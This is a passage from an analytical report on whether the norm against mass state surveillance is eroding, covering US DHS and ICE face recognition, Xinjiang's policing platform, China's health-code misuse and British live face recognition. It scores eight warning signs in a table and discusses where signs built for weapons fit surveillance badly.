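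The most serious accusation comes from three observers of immigration raids, who sued the Department of Homeland Security in July 2026. They allege that it illegally recorded them and then cancelled their membership of programmes that speed trusted travellers through border checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). Court records in a Maine case show that ICE's files on a person can feed into border screening, but not that officials set out to punish observers (Kimery's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, 2026). In a video, an agent in Maine mentioned a database of domestic terrorists to one observer, but the department has denied keeping one.

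Within about a year, a tool for checking travellers was being used to check strangers, and perhaps critics. British police widened their use of face recognition over a decade, through published policies and two major court cases.

### Political control in China

China's government openly uses surveillance to keep political order. Its most intensive system is in Xinjiang, a north-western region where many people are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2014 attackers killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming and 39 at a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. The authorities blamed Uyghur separatists and began a campaign against terrorism. They faced a real threat, and they say Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016.

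Police in Xinjiang built a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officers' visits to homes. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its phone app for officers. The app prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided their own front door or had certain messaging programs on their phones. A leaked official document showed that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", in camps they could not leave, and put 706 in criminal detention.

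These figures help explain why the absence of attacks is a poor defence of the system. Hardly any of those people can have been planning violence. Detaining such a large share of a population may well prevent some attacks, even if the software cannot identify terrorists. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other minorities might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the report and said it had closed the training centres in 2019.

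Elsewhere in China, officials also used a health system beyond its original purpose. During the pandemic, phone apps gave each person a coloured code, and a red one meant quarantine. In June 2022 officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red. Many had lost access to their savings and were planning to protest. After a national outcry, the authorities punished five officials. Even in a state that controls political life this closely, many people evidently considered it shameful to use a health app against protesters, and the government felt it had to agree. That November, though, police used phone data and searched people's phones to find those who had protested against the pandemic rules.

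China has also restricted how private companies use face recognition. Since June 2025, companies that use it to verify customers' identities have generally had to offer another method. The rules restrict the state much less.

### The eight signs applied

The table scores the rule that a government needs a law, a good reason and independent oversight before it identifies, tracks or profiles large numbers of people. It covers the United States, Britain and the European Union, whose governments all profess that rule. China is left out because it had no earlier period of compliance to decline from. The starting point is the end of 2015, soon after Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records. "Partial" and "clear" mean the same as in the earlier tables.

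| Sign | End of 2015 | December 2026 | Change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Justification replaces denial | Clear | Clear | Little | Medium |
| 2. Exceptions and redefinition | Partial | Clear | Worse | Medium |
| 3. More frequent and wider use | Partial | Clear | Worse | High |
| 4. Weaker reaction by others | Partial | Partial | Cannot be compared | Low |
| 5. Legal retreat | Absent | Partial | Mixed | Medium |
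| 6. Preparation for routine use | Partial | Clear | Worse | High |
| 7. Loss of guardians | Absent | Partial | Worse | Medium |
| 8. Softer opinion | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be compared | Low |

Sign 1 appeared before 2015. The American government defended its phone records programme after Snowden exposed it, and in November 2015 Britain's home secretary, Theresa May, told Parliament that British agencies had long collected phone data in bulk. Governments still deny using surveillance against lawful protest, so the narrower rule against this use has eroded less.

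The best evidence for sign 2 is that border technology has moved onto American streets and that agencies buy data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Hungary's law on Pride marches is evidence from a second government. The EU's exceptions are weaker evidence, because the Act that contains them also created the prohibition.

Sign 3 is clear for face recognition, which has gone from trials to millions of scans a year in Britain and has spread from airports to streets in the United States. The number of Section 702 targets has nearly quadrupled since 2015. Some uses have declined, including the FBI's searches for information about Americans.

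Sign 4 gives little guidance. Foreign governments reacted angrily in 2013 to NSA surveillance of their own leaders and citizens, but they have said much less about London's cameras or ICE's app.

The evidence on sign 5 is mixed. New Orleans weakened its ban and Hungary's law expanded police powers. But the EU passed its AI Act, the British government promised a law, and the US Congress let Section 702 lapse.

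On sign 6, the British government has paid for more vans and the Met has chosen sites for permanent cameras. ICE plans to let local police in more than a thousand other agencies make the same checks. In both countries, officials are planning for officers to use face recognition every day.

Most of the evidence for sign 7 comes from the United States. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the oversight board that had criticised the phone records programme, leaving the board without a quorum. Two months later the Department of Homeland Security dismissed most of the staff of its civil rights office. In Britain, by contrast, the biometrics commissioner has called for "a meaningful regulatory regime" (Webster, 2026, *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*), and the government has promised a watchdog with legal powers.

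The Metropolitan Police reports that 80 to 85 per cent of Londoners support live face recognition. But those polls are recent, and a question about catching wanted criminals does not measure support for mass surveillance. Many people may also have no settled view. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) suggests that American intelligence surveillance was probably last a mainstream topic in 2013.

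Four signs have worsened, including two that concern conduct, and the evidence comes from separate sources. This is enough to suspect erosion, since a norm existed beforehand. The case for erosion is strongest for the United States since 2025, where wider use coincided with the removal of overseers. In Britain, police practice ran about ten years ahead of specific legislation, and the promised law could restrain that practice or merely approve it.

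### Where signs built for weapons fit badly

Researchers can count gas attacks as separate events, but a camera scans all day, so they have to choose how to measure its use. That choice can determine whether surveillance appears to be rising or falling. If the Met replaced ten van visits a month with one permanent camera, its number of deployments would fall while the number of people scanned rose.

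People under mass surveillance may not know it, unlike soldiers who have been gassed. Someone in London whose face was scanned and matched nothing on a watchlist may not have noticed the sign about the cameras, and an American whose messages the NSA collected will almost certainly never find out. Evidence comes from official statistics, lawsuits and leaks, and the figures for Xinjiang are available largely because someone leaked them. Countries that publish the most can therefore easily look the worst.

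Other states also have little reason to object. Poison gas threatens every army, but one government's surveillance of its residents does no direct harm to other governments, and they could not sensibly retaliate by watching their own residents. Many governments also want the same tools. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even debating the report on Xinjiang. Sign 4 would work better for surveillance if it counted the reactions of courts, parliaments and city councils inside the country.

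Legal changes are also harder to interpret. A state that leaves a weapons treaty removes a prohibition, but the lapse of a surveillance law may remove a permission, as would happen if Congress let Section 702 expire. Preparation is not clearly separate from use, either. Mines in a Finnish warehouse hurt nobody, but a database built for future use already contains people's private details.

It would probably be more informative to compare a system at two dates by the purposes its rules allow, whom officials may put on its lists, and how long it keeps data on everyone else. In Britain, the Met says it immediately deletes the biometric data of a passer-by who matches nobody, while in the United States, ICE's internal document allowed the agency to keep a citizen's photograph for 15 years.
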